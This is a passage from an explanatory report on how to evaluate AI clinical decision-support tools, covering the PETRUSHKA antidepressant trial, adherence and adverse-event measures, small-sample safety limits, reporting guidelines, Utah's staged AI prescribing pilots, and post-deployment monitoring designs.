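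Some models change slowly. Aifred's model was trained on trials run between 1991 and 2016, and tools like PETRUSHKA rank drugs that have been on sale for decades. A new version of such a tool will often recommend the same drug as the old one. If the two versions agree for 95% of patients, any difference in the quality of their advice comes from the other 5%. The developer can look for that difference in old randomised trials before deciding whether a new trial is necessary.

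This works poorly for a general-purpose chatbot. Its answers are free text, they can change with the wording of the question, and the company that runs it may replace the whole model at once. Clinicians might also follow a more fluent version more often, whether or not it is right. A trial of an older model is therefore weak evidence about a newer one. The Kenyan result does not show that a newer model would fail, and a success would not have shown that it was safe. A hospital that wants to use such a system would have to keep comparing patients' outcomes for as long as the model keeps changing, for instance by introducing the tool to clinics in random order.

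## Adherence and adverse events as measures

The primary care clinician who asked for a trial of an antidepressant tool also hoped that patients would be more likely to take their medication and less likely to develop side effects that make them stop. Even if a model correctly predicts that a drug would relieve a patient's depression, the patient is unlikely to benefit if they stop taking it in the second week.

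Many patients stop taking antidepressants early. In *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, the protocol for the PETRUSHKA project, Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues (2019) note that a fair trial generally takes six to eight weeks, but most antidepressant prescriptions in UK primary care cover less than 30 days. Two of the main reasons they give for stopping are early side effects and the impression that the drug isn't doing much. Patients who stop suddenly, instead of tapering the dose over four weeks or more, also risk withdrawal symptoms.

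### What each measure counts

Adherence here means that a patient takes a treatment as prescribed. Researchers also use the word for clinicians who act on a tool's recommendation and for hospitals that deliver the care a guideline calls for. Tomlinson and colleagues use it for patients, while *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) lists it among outcomes for clinicians. A general practitioner could accept every recommendation while half the patients don't take their tablets, so a developer who advertises "improved adherence" should specify whose adherence improved.

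Researchers usually measure long-term adherence by the proportion of days covered, which is the share of days on which a patient had the drug to hand, calculated from pharmacy records. A patient who collects 45 days' supply in a 56-day period scores about 80%, a common cut-off for calling someone adherent. Pharmacy records are cheap and cover huge numbers of people, but they show only that the patient collected the tablets. The measure also doesn't distinguish someone who skips every fifth tablet from someone who takes all of them for 45 days and then quits.

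Discontinuation is simpler to measure, since it only requires knowing whether the patient has stopped the drug by a set date. In the PETRUSHKA trial, clinicians recorded this at study visits, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022). Discontinuation for any cause includes every patient who stops, whatever the reason. Tomlinson and colleagues chose it as their main outcome because it combines the patient's and the clinician's opinions of how well a drug works and how tolerable it is. They also count a change of drug as discontinuation, so a patient who moves from sertraline to mirtazapine in the third week has discontinued sertraline, although a pharmacy record might show an antidepressant on all 56 days.

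Discontinuation for adverse events counts only patients who stop treatment because of something unwanted that happened during it. This measure is more subjective than discontinuation for any cause because someone has to decide why the patient stopped. A patient who feels sick every morning and is no less depressed could truthfully give either reason.

A serious adverse event kills the patient, threatens their life, puts or keeps them in hospital, or leaves lasting disability. A severe headache that passes in an afternoon is usually not serious in this sense. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, advises investigators to report adverse events whether or not the treatment seems to have caused them. Some will come from the illness itself, and comparing the trial groups helps to show how many.

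Routine records are a poor source for these measures. The PETRUSHKA developers had primary care records for more than 25 million people in England, but Ostinelli and colleagues found that adverse events were recorded inaccurately and incompletely, so they took their side-effect data from randomised trials instead.

### How PETRUSHKA uses patients' preferences

Side effects make up a third of PETRUSHKA's score. The tool divides that third among 30 common complaints, such as nausea, weight gain and insomnia, according to the patient's preferences. Two people with the same age, symptoms and medical history can therefore get different lists of recommended treatments if one most wants to avoid weight gain and the other most wants to avoid insomnia.

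The patient answers on their own device while the clinician watches on another. The tool then shows its three best options, with dots for how strongly it recommends each and the predicted chance of the side effects the patient picked. It reveals a drug's name only after the patient and clinician have chosen it, so a familiar name can't sway them.

The part of this tool that forecasts how a patient would do on fluoxetine is machine learning. The developers fitted a conventional regression and a neural network, then trained a second neural network to combine the two. To compare the drugs, they used network meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining trials that tested different pairs of drugs. The tool adds the same fluoxetine forecast to every drug's comparison, so the neural networks can't change how the drugs rank on symptoms. For stopping, the tool multiplies the patient's odds of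 stopping fluoxetine by an odds ratio for each drug, and these ratios don't vary from patient to patient. If a drug's odds ratio is 0.8, a patient with a 10% chance of stopping fluoxetine has an 8% chance of stopping that drug, and a patient with a 40% chance has a 35% chance. The gap between the drugs is wider for the second patient, so stopping counts for more in that patient's ranking. This is about the only way the machine-learned part can alter the advice.

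PETRUSHKA is a machine-learning tool that relies mostly on ordinary statistics to choose a drug. That may reassure clinicians who distrust opaque models, but it also makes the PETRUSHKA trial weak evidence for tools like Aifred's, in which a neural network compares the drugs directly.

### The PETRUSHKA trial

Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, randomised 540 adults with depression (median age 35) at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, 271 to the tool and 269 to usual care. The trial was designed to detect a fall in discontinuation at eight weeks from 25% to 15%, and the result was very close to that.

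| By eight weeks | With the tool (241 patients) | Usual care (252 patients) | Difference | Patients needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped or changed the drug, any cause | 41 (17.0%) | 69 (27.4%) | 10.4 points | 10 |
| Stopped or changed it because of adverse events | 22 (9.1%) | 39 (15.5%) | 6.3 points | 16 |

The number needed to treat is 9.6 (1 divided by the difference of 0.104), so clinicians would have to use the tool with about ten patients for one more to be on the original drug at eight weeks. The adjusted relative risk was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). A simple calculation from the counts gives a number needed to treat between 6 and 32. For adverse events the range is 8 to 170, because the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

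Side effects account for about three-fifths of the tool's advantage, as one would expect from a tool that asks about them. Some of the rest came from fewer patients switching drugs. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 15 patients with the tool and 27 without it had switched to another antidepressant by eight weeks. If the trial counted all of them as discontinuing, 26 and 42 patients, respectively, stopped without starting another drug, or 11% and 17%. By that stricter count, the number needed to treat is 17.

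The percentages leave out 47 of the 540 patients, 30 from the tool group and 17 from usual care. Twenty were ineligible, and the other 27 were eligible but missing from the main analysis. If all 47 had stopped their drug, the rates would be 26% and 32%, a gap that chance could easily explain. That is a harsh assumption, particularly for the ineligible patients. If the missing patients stopped at the same rate as the usual-care group, the gap would still be about nine points.

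### Symptoms, and who rated them

The evidence that patients felt better is much weaker. Patients' ratings of their depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the group with the tool averaged 7.1 on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire, compared with 9.2 in usual care, a difference of 1.92 points after adjustment (0.78 to 3.06). Both groups had improved substantially from a starting average of 16.6. Anxiety scores at 24 weeks were also lower with the tool, at 4.6 against 5.8 on a 21-point scale.

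Only 129 patients in each group supplied a depression score at 24 weeks, about half of those eligible. If the scores of the missing half differed by two points in the opposite direction, the advantage would disappear. The patients also knew which group they were in, and someone who has just helped to choose a personalised treatment may rate its results generously. According to Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026), assessors who did not know the groups found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. Cipriani and colleagues state in their abstract that the lack of double blinding and the large amount of missing data limit the validity of the results.

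Knowing the group assignment could also have influenced discontinuation. A patient may put up with nausea for longer on a drug they picked, and a clinician may be slower to change one that the software recommended. A clinician who only wants patients to stay on treatment would still see that as a benefit. But it would have come from the conversation, and a printed list of side effects might prompt the same conversation.

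Cipriani acknowledges in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* that the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. The investigators had ruled out a double-blind design on ethical grounds. In a passage that Gratzer (2026) quotes in his newsletter on psychiatric research, they argue that a placebo tool would have made random recommendations, which could have harmed people. But a sham tool could ask the same questions and recommend whatever local doctors usually prescribe, so nobody would be worse off than in usual care. Cipriani says his team's next trial will be double-blind.

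A third explanation is the mix of drugs prescribed, apart from any effect of matching or conversation. Mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine made up 81% of prescriptions in the tool group, while 52% of patients in usual care got sertraline. Perhaps a rule such as "start everyone on escitalopram" would have kept just as many people on treatment. The trial had no group that followed such a rule, so it can't exclude this possibility, and the same doubt applies to Aifred's model.

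The benefit seems to have come from primary care, where 16% of patients discontinued with the tool and 28% without it. Psychiatric Times reports no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists already know a wider range of drugs, and Gregory Simon, who wrote the accompanying editorial, adds that patients who seek out a specialist may be more motivated to continue. Both ideas are plausible, but subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people, far too few to show whether the tool fails in psychiatric clinics. Of these, five of 15 discontinued with the tool and three of 18 without it.

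Despite these faults, PETRUSHKA comes closer than any other trial described so far to what the primary care clinician asked for. It gave the tool to ordinary general practitioners and counted how many of their patients were still on the drug. Simon, whose editorial Gratzer also quotes, thinks choosing treatment by patients' preferences brings important benefits "with little risk, cost, or treatment delay".

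### Why a small trial can't show that a tool is safe

Suppose that none of the 42 patients in a trial's tool group has a serious adverse event. AID-ME's tool group was that size. It is tempting to conclude that the tool is safe, but if 7% of patients treated this way have a serious event, the chance of seeing none among 42 is

0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05

Even if none of 42 patients is hospitalized because of a treatment, the result is still compatible with a true rate of about 7% by the usual 5% standard. When no events occur, dividing 3 by the number of patients gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, and 3 ÷ 42 is about 7%. Few clinicians would call a treatment safe if it might put one patient in 14 in the hospital.

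The PETRUSHKA group had two serious adverse events, and Gratzer quotes the investigators' judgement that neither the tool nor the drug caused them. Finding no serious events caused by the tool among that group's 271 patients is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.1%. The trial also excluded people who needed urgent care, including those with plans for suicide, so it provides no evidence about the patients for whom a wrong choice might matter most.

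Showing that a tool makes harm more common than usual care does takes many more patients than ruling out an absolute rate. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a doubling of serious events from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 patients per group. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 per group, roughly twice as many as GOLDEN BRIDGE II had in each group. Outcome trials of treatment-recommendation tools can therefore show whether patients stop their drugs because of nausea, which is common, but they will almost never show whether a tool causes a rare, catastrophic harm.

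A judgement that the tool "did not cause" a particular adverse event is hard to verify. If the software recommends mirtazapine and the patient faints, the drug may well be the cause. But the recommendation caused the harm only if the clinician would otherwise have prescribed something safer, and nobody can observe that for a single patient.

### What trial reports disclose about errors and harms

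Many medical journals require authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain, including all important harms or unintended effects in each group. Under CONSORT-AI, an extension published in 2020, investigators should also describe any analysis of the system's performance errors and how they identified them, or explain why they did no such analysis. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* justifies this request on the grounds that AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee, and that a hospital chain can install a faulty system in all its hospitals at once.

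A report can satisfy the item fairly easily by explaining that nobody looked for errors. Errors are also not the same as harms, since a clinician may spot and reject a dangerous dose recommendation, or a patient may react badly to a sensible choice. Errors in treatment recommendations are often impossible to identify because nobody knows what the right drug was. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the plan for a review of AI trials, notes that researchers still lack a shared understanding of how to analyse such errors and which harms to look for.

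Reviews disagree about how often trials report errors, mostly because they score differently. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that 77% of 65 trials met the reporting item on errors, but they counted "not applicable" as meeting it. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, gave credit only to reports that covered every part of the item, including how the investigators had found errors and what they had done to limit the risk. Only 27 of 74 reports (36.5%) did. Nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI.

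Studies also report adverse events inconsistently. *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems* (Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek, 2024) reviewed 19 studies that compared AI decision support with standard care and measured patients' health. Eight (42%) documented adverse events, and none of those reported an increase. This is weak reassurance because the median study had 243 patients, or roughly 120 per group, and seeing no serious events in a group that size is compatible with a true rate of 2.5%.

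Naye and colleagues reviewed 11 primary care studies, only two of which specified their safety outcomes in advance. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool or overrode it, so if a patient had been harmed, readers couldn't have told whether the clinician had followed the tool's advice.

Incomplete reporting of adverse events is not limited to AI trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 133 trial reports published in six general medical journals in 2006 and 2007, of which 48% gave no information on patients who withdrew because of an adverse event. PETRUSHKA's report does better, with discontinuation for adverse events among its headline results.

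*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a review of all 12 patient safety reports that staff filed over ten weeks, seven from the group whose clinicians had an AI tool and five from the group without it. Reviewers assessed whether care had lapsed, how serious the consequences were, and whether the tool had contributed or could have helped. The tool's warnings were also recorded for the clinicians who couldn't see them. In three of the five cases without the tool, a hidden warning might have prevented the lapse, which in one case was an unsafe prescription for a newborn. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's suggestions had created a new risk. Twelve reports are too few to compare rates between the groups, and they leave out any problems that staff didn't notice or report. However, reviewing individual cases can show how a tool goes wrong, which comparing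 rates can't.

### When staying on a drug is a poor stand-in for benefit

Cipriani told HCPLive that staying on an antidepressant for two months is a meaningful sign that the patient tolerates it and that it may be working. Adherence is a reasonable measure when the drugs are about equally effective, because the one that the most patients tolerate will then help the most people. It is less reliable when their effectiveness differs. For example, if 90 of 100 patients stay on drug A and 40% of those recover, while 75 of 100 stay on drug B and 55% of those recover, drug A has far fewer discontinuations, but fewer patients recover on it (36, compared with about 41 on drug B).

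A tool's design can also favour the outcome being measured. PETRUSHKA's score gives two-thirds of its weight to stopping treatment and side effects, and one-third to symptoms. At eight weeks, the trial found a clear difference in stopping but none in symptoms. This weighting may well reflect what patients want, but it makes discontinuation the outcome on which the tool was most likely to succeed.

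Stopping a drug is sometimes the right decision, because a patient who is no better after several weeks may need a different one. Such a change still counts as a discontinuation. The PReDicT trial, which used a face-reading test, aimed to make these changes happen earlier. If it had used discontinuation as its main outcome, as PETRUSHKA did, the tool could have looked like a failure because it led to earlier changes.

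Patients who stay on a drug do not necessarily feel well on it. Some endure side effects at home, as one interviewed clinician feared, and a measure based on discontinuations counts them as successes. Asking about symptoms and side effects at the same visit would identify these patients, but only if they come back. In the PETRUSHKA trial, about half of the patients did not provide a depression score at the 24-week assessment.

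Adherence makes no sense as a measure for sepsis, because intensive-care patients don't decide whether to take their vasopressors, and staff usually stop the drug because the patient's blood pressure has recovered. A clinician who asks for fewer side effects from a sepsis tool wants to know about harms such as fluid on the lungs, damage from too much vasopressor, and kidney failure. Investigators would have to count these separately in each group, since a very sick patient can develop all of them without any bad advice.

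## Evidence from tools in use

Using a tool in a hospital for years may reveal rare harms that an outcome trial misses. It can also help clinicians answer questions that a published trial leaves open, such as whether the tool suits a particular clinic's patients. A cautious hospital introduces a tool in four steps and can stop after any of them.

| Step | What it measures | What would stop the rollout | Which request it answers |
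|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation, on the hospital's own past records | Whether forecasts hold for local patients | Forecasts that are far off, overall or for one group; advice to use treatments the clinic doesn't offer | Evidence from "patients like mine" |
| Silent trial, on live patients, with the output hidden from the staff treating them | Whether data arrive in time, and how often the advice differs from what clinicians do | Missing or late data; advice that reviewers judge dangerous | Patients like mine, as they are now |
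| Limited release with review | What clinicians do with the advice, and early harms | A serious adverse event; reviewers who often disagree with the tool; staff who ignore it | Colleagues' experience |
| Continuing monitoring | Changes in the patients, the advice, its acceptance and the outcomes | Worsening results; an update that changes the advice | Continuing data |

None of these steps shows that the tool makes patients better unless clinicians also treat similar patients without it.

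### Local records and silent trials

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed clinicians who used a machine-learning sepsis alert. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patient population in the validation study "looks like the patients that I'm treating".

A model that performs equally well at two hospitals can be useful at only one of them. Suppose an alert catches 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 4% of the others. At a hospital where 4% of patients have sepsis, it would flag 320 patients correctly and 384 wrongly out of every 10,000, so 45% of alerts would be right. At a hospital where 1% have sepsis, it would flag 80 correctly and 396 wrongly, so 17% would be right. Staff at the second hospital would probably soon stop looking at the alerts.

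A clinic learns less from local validation when a tool recommends treatments than when it only predicts outcomes. Suppose an antidepressant tool predicts that 20% of local patients on sertraline will stop taking it within eight weeks, and 35% do. The tool's ranking of drugs may still be right, because something local, such as short prescriptions, could raise the stopping rate for every drug. The clinic's records can't show whether the ranking is right, because its doctors chose which patients got each drug.

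A silent trial runs the software on current patients without showing clinicians its advice. It catches errors that tests on old records miss. The AI Clinician's training data included laboratory results that would have reached clinicians too late. In a silent trial, the software can use only the results that have arrived. Because clinicians don't see the advice, anchoring can't affect how often they agree with it.

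The most useful number from a silent trial may be how often the tool and the clinicians differ, which developers can measure without changing anyone's treatment. Suppose the tool and the clinicians differ for 10% of patients, and the tool's choice would raise the recovery rate among those patients by ten percentage points. The gain across all patients is then at most one point, and a trial to detect a rise from 30% to 31% would need about 33,000 patients per group.

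Hiding a tool's advice from clinicians during testing can harm patients if the advice is good. In the primary care safety reports, a warning that clinicians couldn't see might have prevented an unsafe prescription for a newborn. Before testing starts, a hospital therefore needs a rule for when someone monitoring the output should alert clinicians.

### A diabetes adviser's first weeks

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline from an international group of experts, covers the next step, in which a few clinicians use a tool with live patients. It asks investigators to report how clinicians used the advice, why they departed from it, and how their performance changed with practice. They should also report errors, harms and changes to the software. The guideline is a checklist for writing reports, so a study that follows it may still describe a tool that doesn't work.

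*Assessing the Utility, Impact, and Adoption Challenges* (Yoon, Goh and colleagues, 2024) describes a diabetes tool at Singapore General Hospital, built from the records of 189,520 patients. The tool uses guidelines and expert opinion to list possible drugs for a patient's blood glucose, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a deep-learning model chooses among them based on expected results. It also shows a score for the chance of reaching the treatment target.

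Thirteen endocrinologists used the tool in their clinics for at least four weeks and then discussed it in focus groups. Several liked it as a safety net. One senior consultant, busy with a patient's glucose, could see at a glance that the cholesterol was off target. Others found faults that a test on past records would probably miss. Notes took minutes to load, sometimes after doctor and patient had already agreed on a plan. One doctor asked whether a plan scoring 48 was really better than one scoring 45. Another had seen the tool suggest a beta blocker as a second drug for patients without heart disease, a choice specialists there would not normally make.

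Every participant had attended an hour of training that covered how the team developed and validated the tool. Even so, a senior consultant said that at the launch "a lot of us were not very sure how it was developed", and gave this as one reason for not using it much. Some endocrinologists thought they were at least as good as the software and that general practitioners would benefit more from it.

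Four weeks is long enough to find slow screens and odd advice but too short to learn whether patients did better. The standard blood test for glucose control reflects the previous two or three months. Yoon, Goh and colleagues say the long-term effects remain unknown and call for a larger comparison with standard care.

### Utah's staged pilots

Utah has written the stages of release into agreements with companies. Its newest pilot, which began in October 2026, lets software from Nolla Health start patients on acne treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each case after the prescription is issued up to the 500th patient, and then check a sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) puts the sample at 10% a month. The software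 works much like a treatment-recommendation tool while physicians approve each prescription, but after the first 100 patients it makes the decision itself.

Two earlier pilots cover prescription renewals. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first, run by the company Doctronic. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the second, run by Legion Health.

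| Pilot | What the software does | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews 192 drugs for chronic conditions | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | – |
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Over 98%, then 99% |
| Nolla Health | Starts acne treatment | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | 95% |

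Starting a treatment takes more judgement than renewing one, yet the acne pilot has the smallest samples and the lowest target. The company reasonably argues that acne is well understood and low-risk, and the software can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

Agreement is the same measure as concordance, and it depends on how the reviewers work. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's renewal decisions, and that the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review. A rate of 91% would miss both other pilots' targets, and 97% would meet only Nolla's. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Seeing the software's answer first may also bias reviewers toward it. Nolla could avoid that by having its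 two physicians write their own prescriptions before they see the software's.

With only 100 patients, chance also affects whether software meets the target. Software with a true agreement rate of exactly 95% would miss it about 38% of the time, and software with a true rate of 90% would meet it about 6% of the time.

Nolla must also have no serious adverse events before it can advance. Seeing no events among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of 3%, and seeing none among 500 is compatible with a rate of 0.6%. Serious harm from acne creams is probably much rarer than that, so even software that recommends treatments poorly could meet this condition. ABC News lists no condition about whether patients' skin improves. The first stage can end after four weeks, before many acne treatments have had time to work.

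Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, objecting that nobody had consulted the board before it began. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and it invited the board to look at the agreement rates as they came in. The state was probably right that patients were safe in the first phase. But physicians were there to catch the errors, so that phase gives little direct evidence about safety when they check only a sample.

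Utah does not endorse the software either, so a clinician who hears that the state "approved" it has learned only that the state permitted a test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes the 12-month acne arrangement as a relaxation of rules and forbids the company from implying state endorsement in its publicity.

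### What monitoring can catch

Legion must send the state monthly figures on accepted and refused renewals, agreement, complaints and adverse outcomes. This is close to the continuing data the Danish psychologists wanted. Monitoring can show that a clinic's patients have changed, or that an update has made the tool recommend one drug for twice as many patients.

Checking a sample is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose a service issues 300 prescriptions a month and one in 500 is dangerously wrong, or about seven a year. A physician who checks 10% of prescriptions would find one of these errors every 17 months on average, which is longer than the acne agreement lasts. In Nolla's third stage, a physician will also review every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor, which should find more of the harmful errors but won't find patients who get a useless cream, have no side effects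 and give up.

Tracking a model's AUROC can also mislead, because a model that helps clinicians prevent the outcomes it predicts will seem to get worse. A hospital needs to follow patients' outcomes and compare them with a baseline.

### How trust grows with use

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that had used a machine-learned sepsis alert for at least six months. The alert detects a condition and doesn't choose a treatment, but few machine-learned tools had been in daily use for so long.

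All 20 clinicians preferred the new model to the rule-based alert it had replaced, which one physician called "irritating" because it kept prompting them to order the same blood test. None fully understood the new model, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed limits. The clinicians didn't think understanding it better would change their decisions. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient, and many had started using it because a colleague or head of department endorsed it or because they had read how the team validated it.

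Later figures from five hospitals suggest that staff took the alert seriously. It fired 31,591 times in 469,419 hospital visits, and clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, compared with a response rate of 6% to 45% for most such systems. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. The alert caught 82% of sepsis cases.

Clinicians could check this tool's alerts at the bedside because the developers had made it wait for a sign of organ damage. The delay increased their trust but lost some of the early warning the tool was meant to provide. Clinicians suggested that they might act on alerts before symptoms appeared if they saw trial evidence, or if they had dismissed an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. Such an experience is weak evidence, because a doctor is likely to remember that patient better than the many false alarms.

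Clinicians can't reliably see from their own patients whether a tool's treatment recommendations help. Suppose a general practitioner treats 50 depressed patients with a tool and compares them with 50 she remembers treating without it. If the tool raises recovery from 30% to 40%, the patients treated with it will still do no better about 17% of the time. If the tool has no effect, they will do better about 46% of the time.

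In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), 11 of 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians linked trust to repeated use and a record of accurate predictions, and nine linked it to published evidence or proven usefulness. One clinician said they would trust a system faster if it had outperformed clinicians in a hospital like their own. Another would let a system list the patients to see first, but not "tell me what dose of drug to use".

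Both groups may be easier to persuade than most clinicians. Henry's team interviewed people who used the alert every day, which excludes anyone who had stopped using it, and one team member was from the company Bayesian Health. Rahman's participants discussed scenarios rather than a tool they had used.

### Comparing accepted and rejected advice

Once a tool is running, its log records which recommendations clinicians accepted. Two of the intensive-care clinicians who tried the sepsis model suggested comparing how patients fared when clinicians accepted its recommendations and when they did not. This costs almost nothing and uses real patients, but it makes a tool look better than it is if clinicians accept its advice mostly for patients who would have survived anyway.

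Suppose clinicians use a tool for 1,000 patients and it has no effect on deaths. Half the patients are easy cases, of whom 5% die, and clinicians accept the tool's advice for 80% of them. The other half are hard cases, of whom 25% die, and clinicians accept the advice for 20% of them.

| | Advice accepted | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 20 deaths among 400 (5%) | 5 among 100 (5%) |
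| Hard cases | 25 among 100 (25%) | 100 among 400 (25%) |
| All | 45 among 500 (9%) | 105 among 500 (21%) |

A tool could pass this test even if following its advice killed another 11 of every 100 patients, because 20% of the accepted group would then die, which is still below 21%.

Comparing easy cases with easy cases and hard cases with hard cases removes the bias in this example because every patient is classified correctly, but real records contain errors. Suppose the records list 20% of the hard cases as easy and 20% of the easy cases as hard. Among the cases recorded as easy, 6% of patients then die when clinicians accept the advice and 15% when they reject it. Among those recorded as hard, the rates are 15% and 24%. The false benefit shrinks from 12 percentage points to about nine, so records that classify 80% of patients correctly remove only a quarter of the bias.

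The bias can also make a tool look harmful. Clinicians in Sivaraman's "consider" group took the advice mainly when they were unsure. If clinicians accept advice mostly in hard cases, the same useless tool appears to more than double the death rate.

In a related test of the diabetes model, the Singapore team compared patients whose past treatment matched the model's choice with patients whose treatment did not, adjusting for differences between the groups. A doctor may have avoided the recommended drug because the patient's kidneys were failing or because the patient had previously stopped taking tablets. If the records don't fully capture such reasons, the matched patients will look better off regardless of how good the model's recommendations are.

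The acceptance log is still worth keeping because it shows which advice clinicians find dangerous or useless, and reading the rejected cases one by one may reveal a fault in the tool.

### Rolling a tool out in random order

Investigators avoid the bias by comparing everyone who had access to the tool with everyone who didn't, whether or not clinicians followed its advice. In the example, 15% of all patients die with or without the tool.

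A hospital group can rarely install software everywhere on the same day, so it can randomly choose which clinics go first, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. In this example, three groups of clinics receive a useless tool at three-month intervals while deaths fall everywhere for another reason. An asterisk marks the periods with the tool.

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
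|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15% | 14%* | 13%* | 12%* |
| Group B | 15% | 14% | 13%* | 12%* |
| Group C | 15% | 14% | 13% | 12%* |

If the groups are the same size, deaths average 12.7% with the tool and 14.3% without it, but the tool did not cause this difference. Comparing clinics within the same months shows this, because 14% of patients died in months 4 to 6 with or without the tool.

The random draw stops managers from starting with the most eager clinics or those with the healthiest patients. It works less well with few clinics, or when staff move between clinics and bring habits they learned from using the tool. The comparison also ends when the last clinic gets the tool, though the group can draw lots again for a major update. Utah's pilots also expand in stages, but they add patients as they arrive and have no comparison group, so the state will learn how often physicians object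 but not whether patients are better off.

The software could also hide its advice for a random selection of patients. This suits a tool that gives separate advice for each patient, like the sepsis model, better than one that teaches clinicians a general habit.

### Use that runs ahead of the evidence

Clinicians have adopted one kind of AI advice much faster than researchers have tested its effect on patients. On 15 October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions with citations to published research. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports the study's main figures. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions, and its monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

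A third of the questions physicians asked concerned treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Yesil (2026) reports in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* that many questions fell outside the physician's specialty, from 35% for oncologists to 88% for emergency doctors. Doctors are less able to spot a wrong answer in an unfamiliar field.

The study has no evidence on patient outcomes, and it did not check whether the answers were correct or changed anyone's care. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Jena says there is still little information on how such use is "impacting patients". *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the company. These ties would matter more if the study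 claimed a benefit instead of counting questions.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies of the platform up to January 2026. The platform did not invent citations and did best on questions that guidelines cover, but it sometimes misread the sources it cited, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. Its answers often reinforced what clinicians had already decided. If that is typical, any benefit or harm to patients comes from the minority of answers that change a decision. The review calls for studies of patient outcomes in real care.

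Doctors who ask for trials may see no contradiction in using OpenEvidence, since they can treat it as a faster way to search the literature and would not expect a search tool to be tested in a randomised trial. But OpenEvidence also composes an answer for the patient in front of the doctor. According to the French commentary, the editorial published with the study warns that a citation does not guarantee that the source has been interpreted correctly or that it applies to the patient.

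Health systems could still test the platform by giving clinics access in random order and following their patients. But about 90% of users come back from one month to the next, so researchers will find it harder each year to recruit clinics that don't already use it.
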